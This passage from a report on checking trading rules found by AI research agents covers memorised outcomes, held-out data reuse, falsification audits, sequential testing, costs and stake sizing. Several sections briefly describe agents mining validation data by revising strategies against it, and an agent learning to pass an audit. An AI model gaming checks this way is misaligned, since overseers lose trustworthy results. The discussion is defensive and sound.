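Other researchers have had better results with hidden names. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite one study in which masked text predicted returns about as well as the original, and another in which headlines without company names did better. The second result suggests that a model's prior information about a company can interfere with its predictions more than it helps. Small, obscure companies are probably harder to identify than Apple. But a model's failure to name a company doesn't prove that it can't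 retrieve what happened to that company, because another clue might be enough.

#### Testing on later data

Data from after the training cutoff give the cleanest test, because the model's training data can't include outcomes that hadn't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models this way on economic statistics by asking for figures before their official release.

The drawback is that there is little data from after the cutoff. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a share price correctly 60% of the time before its cutoff and 50% of the time in 40 cases afterwards. The standard error for 40 cases is about 8 percentage points, so the drop could easily be luck. A score of 58% in the later cases would be equally weak evidence that memory had played no part. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to using a small later sample as a supporting check on results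 from the training period. They argue that a later sample large enough to be informative should be the main test.

#### Models trained only on older text

Another approach is to train a separate model for each date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve small models, each trained on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to label 61,290 company news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then formed a portfolio by buying the shares with good news and selling short those with bad news.

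The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the previous year's model labelled each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model labelled them all. Most of the performance therefore did not depend on knowledge of the future, but the usual kind of backtest would have overstated the Sharpe ratio by about 14%.

Yan and colleagues think the gap is unlikely to come from the newest model simply being better at reading headlines, because they trained every model from scratch on about the same amount of text. They also found that the part of the newest model's labels that differed from the earlier models' labels predicted returns by itself. But ChronoGPT, another family of dated models in the same test, performed poorly and did not show the same gain.

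Dated models are much weaker than the models that run research agents. The 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge, which is about what guessing would score. It can label a headline, but it couldn't carry out the prepaid-expenses analysis. A firm could still use such a model for one step, such as judging the tone of old annual reports, and see how much the result changes.

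#### When the memory is wrong

A model's memory of past events doesn't always make a backtest look better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested recall of 100 past events and found it approximate. For example, a model could correctly identify a song that had reached number one but get the date wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports that confident but false memories harmed forecasts more than missing ones. If a model misremembers which company collapsed, that error could hide a real pattern as well as create a false one.

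The firm can avoid most of these problems by letting the agent write the code but keeping the language model's judgements out of the backtest. If the rule needs such judgements, the analyst can ask the model in a fresh session what happened to a sample of the companies. Correct answers show that memory could be affecting the result, though wrong answers or refusals don't rule it out.

### How much a clean result is worth

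If the prepaid-expenses result passes all of these checks, the firm knows that the pattern is in the historical data, but not whether it will last. Its estimate of the chance that the rule will make money rises only from about 25% to 29%.

The checks are more useful if the firm overestimated the chance that the calculation was right. If that chance was only 60%, instead of the 90% the firm assumed, the rule had about a 17% chance of making money before the checks, and passing them would raise it to the same 29%. A failed check can be even more useful. If it shows that the whole 0.60% came from accounts dated too early, the firm can drop the rule after a day's work instead of waiting years for poor live returns.

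## Checking that a pattern is more than chance and persists

Even if every figure in the prepaid-expenses backtest is right, the pattern could still be luck. To test that, the firm needs out-of-sample returns, which did not influence the agent's choice of rule.

### Held-out data and walk-forward tests

One source of such returns is a *held-out period*, set aside before the search begins. Suppose the firm had given the agent only the first 180 months, then calculated the chosen rule's average return over the last 60. The standard error of a 60-month average is 3.1% / √60, or 0.40%. If the rule truly earned 0.60% a month, its expected t-statistic in the held-out period would be 1.5, so five years of data could easily fail to confirm a real pattern. A clear failure would be more informative, because an average of −0.60% would be three standard errors below 0.60%.

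Splitting the 240 months now wouldn't give the firm this test, because the agent has already picked the rule for its average over the whole period. A lucky rule's good months are as likely to fall in the last 60 as anywhere else, so even a worthless rule with this record would typically have averaged about 0.60% in those months.

A *walk-forward test* repeats the exercise year by year. The agent searches years 1 to 10 and picks a rule, which the firm scores in year 11. The agent then searches years 1 to 11, the firm scores its choice in year 12, and so on up to year 20. This gives 120 months of returns, none of which influenced the choice of the rule that earned them. The chosen rule may change from year to year, so the test mainly shows how well the agent's method of finding patterns has worked. The test would also be evidence for the prepaid-expenses pattern if the agent kept choosing that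 pattern and it kept making money the following year.

A walk-forward test can't rule out that a pattern comes from something the language model memorized in training. *EverMine* (2026), a study of agents that look for trading signals over many rounds, also mentions this limit.

If the firm has monthly returns for every candidate, it can also measure how often its search picks candidates that later perform poorly, without using held-out data. Gençay divides the search period into 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight of them, a program finds the best candidate in those eight blocks and checks its rank in the other eight. The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits in which that candidate ranks in the bottom half in the other eight blocks. If all the candidates are worthless, it is about 50% on average.

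### Why a held-out period wears out

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that people rarely use a held-out dataset only once. Each time they consult it, they learn something about it that can influence what they try next.

Even a little information about held-out results can make a worthless strategy look good. Suppose an agent writes 25 worthless, independent rules and learns only whether each one made money in the held-out 60 months. It then reverses the rules that lost money and combines all 25 in equal parts. After the reversals, every rule has a positive held-out return, which averages about 0.8 of its standard error. Combining the rules leaves that average return unchanged but divides the standard error by √25 = 5. The worthless combination therefore has a t-statistic of about 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 and an annual Sharpe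 ratio of about 1.8.

This is much worse than ordinary multiple testing, where the best of the 25 rules would have a t-statistic of about 2.2. A Bonferroni correction for 26 tests doesn't help, since it still leaves the combination with a p-value of about 0.002. The agent has picked the best of the 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations that the 25 answers allow. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes a similar trick and warns that the usual guarantees become meaningless once the number of consultations reaches the number of observations.

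Research agents are prone to this because they learn from their results. *Agentic Trading* warns that an agent that keeps revising a strategy to improve its validation score is mining the validation data, and recommends a sealed test set that the agent never sees. *EvoQuantLab* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own research methods, also keeps the final test results out of the agent's feedback. Huang and Fan did not use results from after 2020 to change thresholds, re-rank formulas or guide the next round.

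People can also compromise the held-out data. If the firm sees a poor result on the 60 held-out months, asks the agent for a better rule and tests it on the same months, those months have become part of the search.

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse held-out data safely, in which the analyst can query the data only through a program. If a result in the held-out data is close to the result in the search data, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes revealing even less, only whether a hypothesis passed. As the 25 rules show, even that can reveal too much when half of all worthless rules pass. It is safer to set a threshold that worthless rules hardly ever reach, because the agent learns almost nothing from a failure it could have predicted.

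These methods suit large datasets better than the firm's small one. A 60-month average already has a standard error of 0.40%, so adding noise could hide even a real return of 0.60%. The firm would do better to write down one rule, test it once on a held-out period, and not use that period for testing again.

### Running the whole procedure on data with nothing to find

Nikolopoulos proposes using a *falsification audit* to test the procedure that found a pattern before judging the pattern itself. The user runs the whole procedure, from preparing the data to placing the trades, on artificial returns that offer no opportunity for profit. If the procedure still seems to make money in a walk-forward test, the user rejects it, whatever it found in real data.

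There are five kinds of artificial data:

- purely random returns;
- returns that switch between calm and volatile periods;
- returns whose volatility rises and fades gradually;
- returns that depend on one market-wide factor and chance;
- prices that bounce between what buyers pay and what sellers receive.

The last kind is misleading. A share may trade at $9.99 when one investor sells and then at $10.01 when another buys, so its price seems to recover. Nobody could have profited from this, because a buyer would already have paid $10.01 at the time of the first trade.

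Nikolopoulos tried several simple procedures 1,000 times each. By chance alone, about 5% of walk-forward results should look significant.

| Procedure | Significant in the search period, random returns | Significant in the walk-forward test, random returns | Significant in the walk-forward test, bouncing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trading | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Best of 100 worthless predictors | 99.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
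| Buying after falls | 5.6% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Using the next day's return | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The audit catches the procedure that, like Gençay's planted rule, uses future data. A deflated Sharpe ratio can miss this problem. But the procedure that picks the best of 100 worthless predictors passes the audit, because its walk-forward results are no better than chance. Passing this stage is evidence against leakage and false profits from trading mechanics, but it does not show whether a particular finding is luck.

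#### The gap between the search and the later test

The second stage uses real data. It takes the absolute value of the winning rule's t-statistic in the search period and subtracts the same rule's t-statistic in the walk-forward test. Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of random daily returns to show how large this gap is when every rule is worthless.

| Independent rules tried | Winner's average t-statistic in the search | Its average t-statistic in the walk-forward test | Gap |
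|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 2.68 |

A longer search makes the best rule look better but doesn't affect how it performs later. The paper also reports the ratio of the two t-statistics, but its text and table give different ratios for 1,000 rules (5.12 and 3.33), so the gap between the t-statistics is the safer measure.

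Suppose the prepaid-expenses rule's t-statistic fell from 3.0 to 0.8 in a clean ten-year test. A search through 200 worthless rules would produce a drop of about that size, 2.2. If the rule truly earned 0.60% a month, its expected t-statistic in the test would be 2.1, a drop of about 0.9. Luck moves the later t-statistic by about 1 in either direction, so one drop can't show whether the rule is real.

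The audit's warning threshold is lenient. It flags a gap only if the gap is larger than in 99% of searches on data with no signal, so it will usually miss a finding that is pure luck. The firm should give more weight to the walk-forward t-statistic than to this warning.

#### Patterns the audit can't see

Nikolopoulos also planted real patterns in simulated data to see whether walk-forward tests would detect them. In these simulations, a large daily price move tended to continue the next day. When 10% of the move carried over, the test detected the pattern 64.0% of the time if moves of more than one standard deviation triggered it, but only 7.5% of the time if the threshold was 2.5 standard deviations. With a threshold of three standard deviations, even when 25% of the move carried over, the test detected a pattern hardly more often than when none existed (6.5%). Moves that large occur on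 only about 3 of the roughly 1,000 days in the test.

A finding that depends on rare events, such as accounting scandals, could therefore be real and still fail every test of this kind. This problem affects the prepaid-expenses rule less because the rule has positions every month.

An agent that knows exactly what the artificial data look like could also learn to pass the audit. To prevent this, Nikolopoulos suggests drawing the settings at random and keeping some of them secret. The published versions simulate one series at a time, so the firm would have to audit its own agent on shuffled company returns, as described earlier.

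#### What the case studies found

Only one of the three case studies supports the abstract's claim that they confirm many apparent findings are artefacts of method. In that study, a deep-learning model for trading an S&P 500 fund earned 0.39% a year more than holding the fund, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.931). The model took positions on 88.7% of volatile days and 69.4% of calm ones, but this need not reflect skill at spotting opportunities, because the same model behaved similarly on artificial returns with nothing to predict.

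The second strategy, which ranked 25 groups of US shares, survived, with a t-statistic of 3.15 over 419 months and 2.71 after adjustment for the market, company size and value.

The third case compared walk-forward testing with random splits, which let a model learn from later dates and then predict earlier ones. Forecasts of the fund's volatility explained almost the same share of the variation under both methods, 21.1% and 21.2%. Random splits are still risky with financial data, but they don't always inflate the result.

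### Counting evidence as it arrives

If a firm runs an ordinary test on a rule's live returns every day and stops at the first p-value below 5%, each test adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real pattern. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, propose a protocol called Promote that allows continuous checking.

The firm first freezes the rule, including its code, data, trading dates and assumed costs. It then records a digital fingerprint of these files, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits them. Only returns after that point count, so the prepaid-expenses rule's 240 months of earlier returns would be excluded.

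The program turns each later return, after costs, into a score between −1 and +1. The evidence starts at 1, and after each period the program multiplies it by

1 + bet × score.

With a bet of 0.2, scores of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.4 give 1.10 × 0.96 × 1.08 = 1.14.

*Betting on Bets* (2026) explains that statisticians often interpret such a product as the wealth of a sceptic who bets against the null hypothesis. If the rule is worthless, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the sceptic's wealth doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long and however often the firm looks. The size of each bet must not depend on the score that follows. Promote averages the results of five fixed bet sizes, from 0.025 to 0.35.

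With several candidates, the firm also has to divide its error budget. If it accepts a 5% chance of ever promoting a worthless rule and splits that equally among 24 candidates, the evidence for each must reach 24 / 0.05 = 480. The firm can't reuse the share of a candidate it drops, and an edited rule counts as a new candidate. An agent can add rules in response to earlier results, as long as the total of all shares given out never exceeds the budget.

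#### False alarms and missed effects

Benhamou and colleagues tested 24 calendar-based trading rules, such as trading at the turn of the month, on US-listed funds and industry portfolios. They made 3,000 artificial histories by randomly reversing the sign of each day's returns, which removes any real effect. In a second experiment, they simulated 3,000 research programmes in which an agent kept choosing new rules that had recently done well, although all future scores were coin tosses.

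| Method | At least one false alarm, 24 fixed rules | At least one false alarm, agent adds rules |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests at the 5% level | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Threshold of 20 for every rule | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| Promote | 0% | 1.8% |

The second experiment is closer to how a research agent works, and it shows why the budget matters. A threshold of 20 protects against chance findings when an agent checks one rule repeatedly, but not when it keeps adding rules.

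To measure what Promote misses, the researchers planted an effect in the fund returns that favoured one of the rules. The histories covered 2,868 trading days, or about 11 years.

| Planted effect per day | Worth to the rule per year | Found by Promote | Median wait when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 10 basis points | 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 days |
| 15 basis points | 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 days |
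| 20 basis points | 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 days |
| 30 basis points | 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 days |

An effect of 15 basis points a day would be very valuable, but Promote missed it three times in ten. When Promote did find it, it typically took about nine years. Repeated testing took a median of 125 days, but it also falsely reported an effect in 23.2% of histories that had none.

Some of the delay arises because Promote is stricter than its stated limit on false alarms requires. It raised none among the 24 fixed rules, although the limit allowed them in 5% of histories. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that thresholds of this type often make tests very conservative. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) states that the most popular sequential test is usually much less powerful than the best test with a fixed end date. A firm that can commit now to testing only once, on a set date, may therefore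 be better off with an ordinary test.

On real returns from January 2015 to May 2026, Promote accepted none of the 24 rules. The highest evidence for any rule was 1.93, far below the 480 required. Only two rules made money on average, and the better one earned 0.087% a year, so the test wasn't rejecting good rules by being too strict. Repeated testing accepted a rule based on January returns in industry portfolios, which lost 0.90% a year over the full period.

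Promote would be very slow for the prepaid-expenses rule. With the best possible bet, the logarithm of the evidence grows each year by roughly half the squared Sharpe ratio, which here is 0.67² / 2 = 0.22. The evidence would take about 13 years to reach 20 and more than 27 years to reach 480. If the true Sharpe ratio were half as large, both would take four times as long.

The protocol is more practical for judging the agent. The earlier mix of nine independent rules has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, and if the firm registered it as a single candidate, it could reach 20 in about a year and a half.

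#### Why a promoted rule may no longer work

Promote tests whether a rule has *never* had a positive expected score since registration. If a rule earned money for eight years and then stopped, the earlier evidence still counts, and the rule may cross the threshold after its profits have ended. Benhamou and colleagues say that crossing the threshold does not certify that the rule is still profitable.

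They suggest that approval should expire and each renewal start again from 1, with a new share of the error budget. This makes later approvals harder to get. With 24 rules and their example schedule, the threshold would be about 790 for the first approval and about 3,160 for the first renewal.

The limits on the score can also hide rare, very large losses. If −1 stands for a loss of 5%, a loss of 20% counts as −1 too. This matters for the prepaid-expenses rule because the price of a share sold short can double or triple. The firm should keep the full returns alongside the scores, as the researchers do.

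### Other countries and periods

The firm can test the pattern on old returns if it can find some that the agent has never used. It could settle the definition of the prepaid-expenses rule, choose a list of countries, then test the rule in all of them and report the failures too. This could show whether the pattern is more than an accident of one sample.

Testing the rule in a single foreign country may not be enough to confirm it. Suppose the rule truly earns 0.30% a month abroad, and its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4%. Over 20 years, its expected t-statistic in one country is only 1.2. Pooling four such countries would raise this to 2.3 if their returns were independent, or to about 1.7 if each pair had a correlation of 0.3.

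A pattern found in the United States could be real even if it doesn't appear abroad. Companies elsewhere may report prepaid expenses under a broader heading, so the ratio may not measure the same thing there. If the pattern is absent only where companies don't list prepaid expenses separately, that is weak evidence against it.

US data from before the 240 months would also help to rule out luck, but they are weak evidence of whether the pattern still works. To check that, the firm can compare the two halves of its own sample. Suppose the rule averaged 1.00% a month in the first ten years and 0.20% in the last ten, and the difference of 0.80% has a standard error of 0.40%. That is fair evidence that the pattern has faded, and 0.20% would be a better starting point for a forecast than the 20-year average of 0.60%. Picking the rule for its 20-year average doesn't bias this comparison, because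 luck that raised the average is equally likely to have fallen in either half. The firm should split the sample at the midpoint, not wherever the contrast is greatest.

### Known risk factors

A real pattern may still add nothing to what investors can already buy. To check this, the firm regresses the rule's monthly returns on those of well-known portfolios, called factors:

rule's return = alpha + exposure × factor return + remainder.

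Alpha is the average return that the factors don't explain.

Suppose one factor buys companies whose total assets grow slowly, sells short those whose assets grow quickly, and earns 0.30% a month. If the prepaid-expenses rule typically moves 1.2% when this factor moves 1%, the factor accounts for 1.2 × 0.30% = 0.36 percentage points of the rule's monthly return, leaving an alpha of 0.24%. If the factor also explains 30% of the variance in the rule's returns, the standard error of alpha is about 0.17% and its t-statistic is 1.4. The rule would then be mostly a bet against expanding companies, and a firm that already holds such a bet would gain little from it, even if the pattern is real.

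Huang and Fan's 12 formulas show how much results can vary. After adjustment for six factors, seven had an alpha with a t-statistic above 2, and one of the others had a negative alpha. The combined portfolio kept nearly all of its return, with an alpha of 41.4% a year compared with an average of about 45% before adjustment. (The 54.81% reported earlier includes compounding.)

The result depends on which factors the test includes. The six used here are the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. They don't include short-term reversal, the tendency of shares to rebound after a sharp fall, which a portfolio that trades daily on prices and volumes could easily be exploiting. For the prepaid-expenses rule, the firm should include accruals and asset growth, and finalize the list of factors before it sees any alphas.

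### Trading costs

Costs are easier to estimate than returns, and they can rule out a trade whether or not the pattern is real. Huang and Fan's assumed cost of 3 basis points per trade lowered their portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 2.715 to 2.211. The difference implies that the portfolio turned over about 110% of its value every day. At that rate, a cost of about 16 basis points per trade would cancel the entire return.

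The prepaid-expenses rule requires much less trading because company accounts change slowly. If the firm replaces a tenth of the shares on each side every month, its sales and purchases across both sides total 40% of the value of one side. At 20 basis points per trade, that costs 0.08% a month. Borrowing the shares it sells short adds about 0.13% a month if the fee is 1.5% a year.

After costs, about 0.40% a month remains if the rule truly earns 0.60%, but only about 0.10% if it truly earns 0.30%. If most of the shares are in small companies and cost 60 basis points to trade, total costs would be about 0.37%, and a real pattern worth 0.30% would lose money.

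Costs also rise with trade size. Gençay assumes the price impact per dollar grows with the square root of the amount traded, so a position four times as large has twice the impact per dollar. The firm should therefore estimate costs for the amount it would invest.

### What a small live trial can show

A year of live returns is too little to show whether the prepaid-expenses pattern is real, but a trial can measure trading costs well. If the cost of a single trade has a standard deviation of 50 basis points, the average over 1,000 trades has a standard error of about 1.6 basis points. The firm would also learn whether it can borrow the shares and whether the accounts arrive in time for the trades.

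The firm can also use the trial to check the backtest. At the end of each month, it runs the backtest code for that month and compares the result with what the portfolio earned. Both figures reflect the same market movements, so the difference is much less noisy than the return. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3% a month, 12 months of data give its average with a standard error of about 0.09%. A backtest that beats the live portfolio by 0.4% a month, after known costs, probably uses information that the firm didn't have when it traded. The firm should repeat the comparison a year later with the updated database, to catch corrections that companies have since made to their accounts.

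A small trial will underestimate the price impact of a full-sized position, so the firm shouldn't assume the trial's costs will stay the same when it invests more. If the firm finalizes and registers the rule before the first trade, the trial's returns can at least count as new evidence in any later test.

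## Deciding how much to stake on a partly checked pattern

A firm can act on a partly checked finding by running a small live trial. It could also risk less, by spending a few hours on a further question, or more, by taking a full position. Pursuing a further question requires hardly any evidence, far less than taking a full position, so reliance should be *graded*, with the stake rising as the finding passes checks. A firm that can only accept or reject findings will drop some real patterns too early and bet too much on some weak ones.

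### Shrinking the estimate once

Before choosing a stake, the firm needs to forecast what the prepaid-expenses rule will earn. The backtest's 0.60% a month is probably too high, because the agent selected the rule for its past return.

The firm could forecast the pattern's return from the record of similar predictors, which kept about half their return in later data. Half of 0.60% a month is 0.30%. The firm could instead multiply 0.60% by the probability that the pattern is real. If that probability is 48%, the upper limit given earlier, and a false pattern earns nothing, the forecast is 0.29% a month.

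Applying both corrections would give 0.14%, which is too low. The average predictor lost half its return partly because some predictors were never real, so the firm would be counting that possibility twice.

The two forecasts are close only because the 48% came from a prior of 1%. A prior of 10% would raise the probability to 91% and the forecast based on it to 0.55%, while a prior of 0.1% would lower them to 8% and 0.05%. The forecast from the record of similar predictors is 0.30% whatever the prior, so the near-agreement is a coincidence and doesn't suggest that either forecast is right.

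To use both kinds of information correctly, the firm has to separate false patterns from real ones that faded. Suppose 75% of the predictors in the record were real and the rest earned nothing later. Then the real ones must have kept 50/75, or 67%, of their return. The forecast for the prepaid-expenses rule becomes 0.48 × 0.67 × 0.60% = 0.19% a month. Trading and borrowing costs were about 0.21%, so the rule would lose a little money if it earned the forecast return, but make a little if it earned 0.30%.

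The record is the safer default for an accounting ratio because using it doesn't require anyone to choose a prior, but it would be a bad guide to a pattern in ticker letters.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the firm is considering a position of about $6 million on each side of the portfolio. If the pattern is false, costs of 0.21% a month lose the firm roughly $150,000 a year. If the pattern is real and keeps its full 0.60%, the firm earns roughly $300,000 a year after costs. With a 48% probability that the pattern is real, trading now is worth

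0.48 × $300,000 − 0.52 × $150,000 = $66,000.

For $20,000, the firm can buy a check that stops 80% of false patterns but also 10% of real ones. If it trades only when the pattern passes, the expected value is

0.48 × 0.90 × $300,000 − 0.52 × 0.20 × $150,000 − $20,000 = $94,000.

Before its cost, the check raises the expected value from $66,000 to $114,000. The firm should therefore not pay more than $48,000 for it.

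A check of about this quality is realistic. In the earlier example of four foreign markets, the firm could require a pooled t-statistic of only 0.84. That would stop 80% of worthless rules and between 7% and 20% of real ones, depending on how closely the markets move together. A t-statistic of 0.84 would be too weak as evidence for a research paper, but the firm only needs to improve its odds.

The value of the same check depends heavily on what the firm believed beforehand.

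| Probability that the pattern is real | Value of trading now | Value of trading only after a pass, before the cost of the check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −$114,000 | −$6,000 | Nothing |
| 19% | −$64,500 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| One in three | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 48% | $66,000 | $114,000 | $48,000 |
| 91% | $259,500 | $243,000 | Nothing |

If a pattern has an 8% chance of being real, the trade would be unattractive even if the pattern passed the check, so the firm should drop it without checking. At 91%, the check would lose the firm more by rejecting real patterns than it would save by stopping false ones. The check is worth most at one in three, where the firm would otherwise be indifferent between trading and not trading.

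This calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer, including delay. If the check takes three months and the pattern lasts only a year, the firm earns $85,500 in the remaining nine months. After paying for the check, it is no better off than if it had traded at once. If the pattern lasts three years, checking first is worth about $294,000, compared with $198,000 for trading at once.

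Crowding could reduce profit more. If agents at other firms have found the same ratio and a real pattern now earns only $150,000, the firm would lose an average of $6,000 by trading immediately. The firm has also sold shares short, which exposes it to rare large losses. A 2% chance each year of losing $2 million costs an average of $40,000 a year, more than half of the $66,000, and a small firm might not survive a $2 million loss.

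### Matching the position to the evidence

Expected value alone would tell the firm to invest either the full $6 million or nothing, since half the position is worth half as much. But luck typically moves a single year's result by about $640,000 in either direction, which is more than twice what a real pattern earns. A firm that wants to limit such swings can use a standard formula from portfolio theory:

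stake = m / (a × s²),

where m is the expected return after costs, s is the standard deviation of returns and a measures how strongly the firm dislikes risk. New evidence about the pattern changes m but has little effect on the other two, so the stake should rise and fall in proportion to m.

Suppose the firm would put $6 million on each side if it were certain that the rule earned 0.60% a month.

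| Evidence | Probability that the pattern is real | Expected monthly return after costs | Stake on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | 0.39% | $6.0 million |
| Before the check | 48% | 0.08% | $1.2 million |
| After a pass | 81% | 0.27% | $4.2 million |
| After a failure | 10% | −0.15% | None |

A pattern with a 48% chance of being real justifies only a fifth of the full stake, not half, because the firm pays the same costs per dollar traded whether or not the pattern is real. An analyst could easily invest five times as much as the evidence supports by taking the backtest at face value.

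### Trades, audits and loans

Whether a finding is worth acting on depends on what a mistake costs. For a simple yes-or-no decision, the user should act if the probability of being right is above

loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong).

For the trade, the threshold is 150,000 / 450,000, or one in three.

An auditor can act on much less evidence. Suppose a query about a company's prepaid expenses costs $500 in staff time, and finding a misstatement early saves the audit firm $10,000. The query is worth sending if it has more than a 5% chance of finding a misstatement. That chance is different from the probability that the pattern in share returns is real, because fast growth in prepaid expenses could predict poor returns without indicating a misstatement, or indicate misstatements that investors had already recognized.

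The same reasoning applies when an auditor chooses which accounting entries to examine. Checking a false lead takes little effort, but an auditor who follows only the agent's leads may miss other kinds of misstatement. The auditor can therefore use the agent's output to add entries to the list, but it is a poor reason to remove any.

A lender needs stronger evidence, and even a rule based on a real pattern may lose money. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from small companies and refuses the 150 whose prepaid expenses have grown fastest. Of these, 12 (8%) would have defaulted, which is twice the rate among the others. If the bank loses $40,000 on each default and makes $5,000 on each loan that is repaid, refusing the 150 avoids $480,000 in losses but gives up $690,000 in profit from the 138 companies that would have repaid.

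The pattern could also stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, landlords may demand a year's rent in advance from business owners who have recently immigrated and have no local credit history, which would give those owners' companies large prepaid expenses. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants are in this position and the rule refuses 60 of them and 90 of the other 900, it refuses 60% of those applicants and 10% of the rest.

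A pattern can be real and still affect one group far more than another, so more evidence that this one predicts default would not solve this problem. Whether such a rule is illegal depends on the jurisdiction. Before letting the pattern change any credit decision, the bank should compare refusal rates between groups and test whether the ratio still predicts default among otherwise similar companies. In the meantime, it could ask fast-growing companies for their leases and insurance contracts, to give each one a chance to explain.

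### What investment firms say they do

Some large investment firms describe relying on AI more for some tasks than for others. Executives from Citadel, Bridgewater Associates and Man Group spoke about AI at a Bloomberg conference in New York, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, published in October 2026. Some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research. But Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge investment ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than let it form an investment case by itself.

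Bridgewater is extending its AI research methods across the firm. Aaron Linksy, a founding member of its AI team, said keeping autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security or operational risks was still an unsolved problem. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned against "cognitive surrender", a term Shaw and Nave also use.

These statements are weak evidence about what works. They come from Hedgeweek's summary of a Business Insider report, and the summary gives no figures on how many AI findings the firms rejected, traded or profited from. Executives also have a reason to sound modern and careful in public, since clients may be listening.

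Opinions at the top of these firms can change quickly, too. In October 2025, Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, said of generative AI that "for uncovering alpha it just falls short", according to people who attended a closed event and spoke to Bloomberg for *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025). Seven months later, Griffin had changed his mind about AI, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage.’*

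Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, from November 2026, quotes Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm. He said that signals developed with AI often improve a strategy enormously in historical simulations but add much less in live trading. He said this happens even with strict walk-forward tests, corrections for multiple testing and precautions against using future data. He finds AI most useful for exploring and implementing ideas from experienced researchers.

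Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management also warned that AI tools can make very big mistakes. His team has collected its own data live for 20 years, so it knows exactly what information it had on any past day. Most firms would have to trust a data supplier for that.

Both men work for established firms, which benefit if investors believe that newcomers with AI tools can't compete. Still, Taylor's account is a reason to assume that checks are less effective than they look. If the $20,000 check stopped only half of false patterns instead of 80%, it would be worth about $25,000 instead of $48,000, only about $5,000 more than it costs.

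### Rules that keep reliance in line

Agreeing in advance on rules for the stake makes it easier for a firm to avoid relying too much on a pattern. A firm that decides its stake as results come in can easily end up doing so, because each good month makes the pattern look better and analysts who have spent weeks on it may not want to drop it.

Before opening the backtest, the analyst should write down how often similar ratios have held up, how large a return would be believable and what the firm would do if the agent had reported nothing. This keeps the backtest from influencing the prior. The note also approximates the first answer that Schemmer and colleagues' measure requires, although for an unexpected pattern the analyst can only write it after the agent's report. After many findings, the firm can use these notes to see how often the agent changed its decisions and whether the changes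 were for the better.

Rejection criteria need numbers. For the prepaid-expenses rule, the firm might decide to stop if:

- delaying the accounts by three months cuts the return below 0.30% a month;
- the pooled t-statistic from the foreign markets is below 0.84;
- live trading costs are above 0.30% a month;
- the live portfolio trails the backtest code by more than 0.25% a month, after known costs, over a year.

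Recent profit is a poor guide to how much to stake, because one year's return is weak evidence of whether a rule works. The firm may still need a loss limit to avoid ruin, but hitting that limit would not prove that the pattern was false.

The stake should increase only when the finding passes a check that the firm named beforehand. The firm could wait to invest until an analyst has verified the data and the calculation and the agent has supplied its search log. It could then trade $1.2 million on each side to measure costs, and increase the stake to $4.2 million only if the foreign-market test succeeds. A good quarter, a more fluent explanation or a second model's agreement would not justify a larger stake.

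Finally, the approval should expire, perhaps after a year. Before renewing it, the firm can review the finding by comparing live results with the backtest, looking for signs of crowding and checking whether the supplier has changed the model behind the agent. If nobody does the review, the position should shrink automatically, so that the firm doesn't keep relying on a finding that nobody has rechecked.

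### Current legal duties

US bank regulators take a graded approach to models, but their guidance doesn't cover research agents. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the rigour of a bank's checks should match how much depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

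Under the same guidance, using a model beyond its intended purpose is an extra source of risk that may call for further analysis. An example would be a bank using a pattern found in share returns to predict default.

The guidance isn't compulsory, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to the agent, but it would probably cover a statistical credit model built on the agent's finding.

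The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a planned request for information on how banks use AI. In June, three unnamed sources told Reuters that examiners had begun asking banks how they use AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

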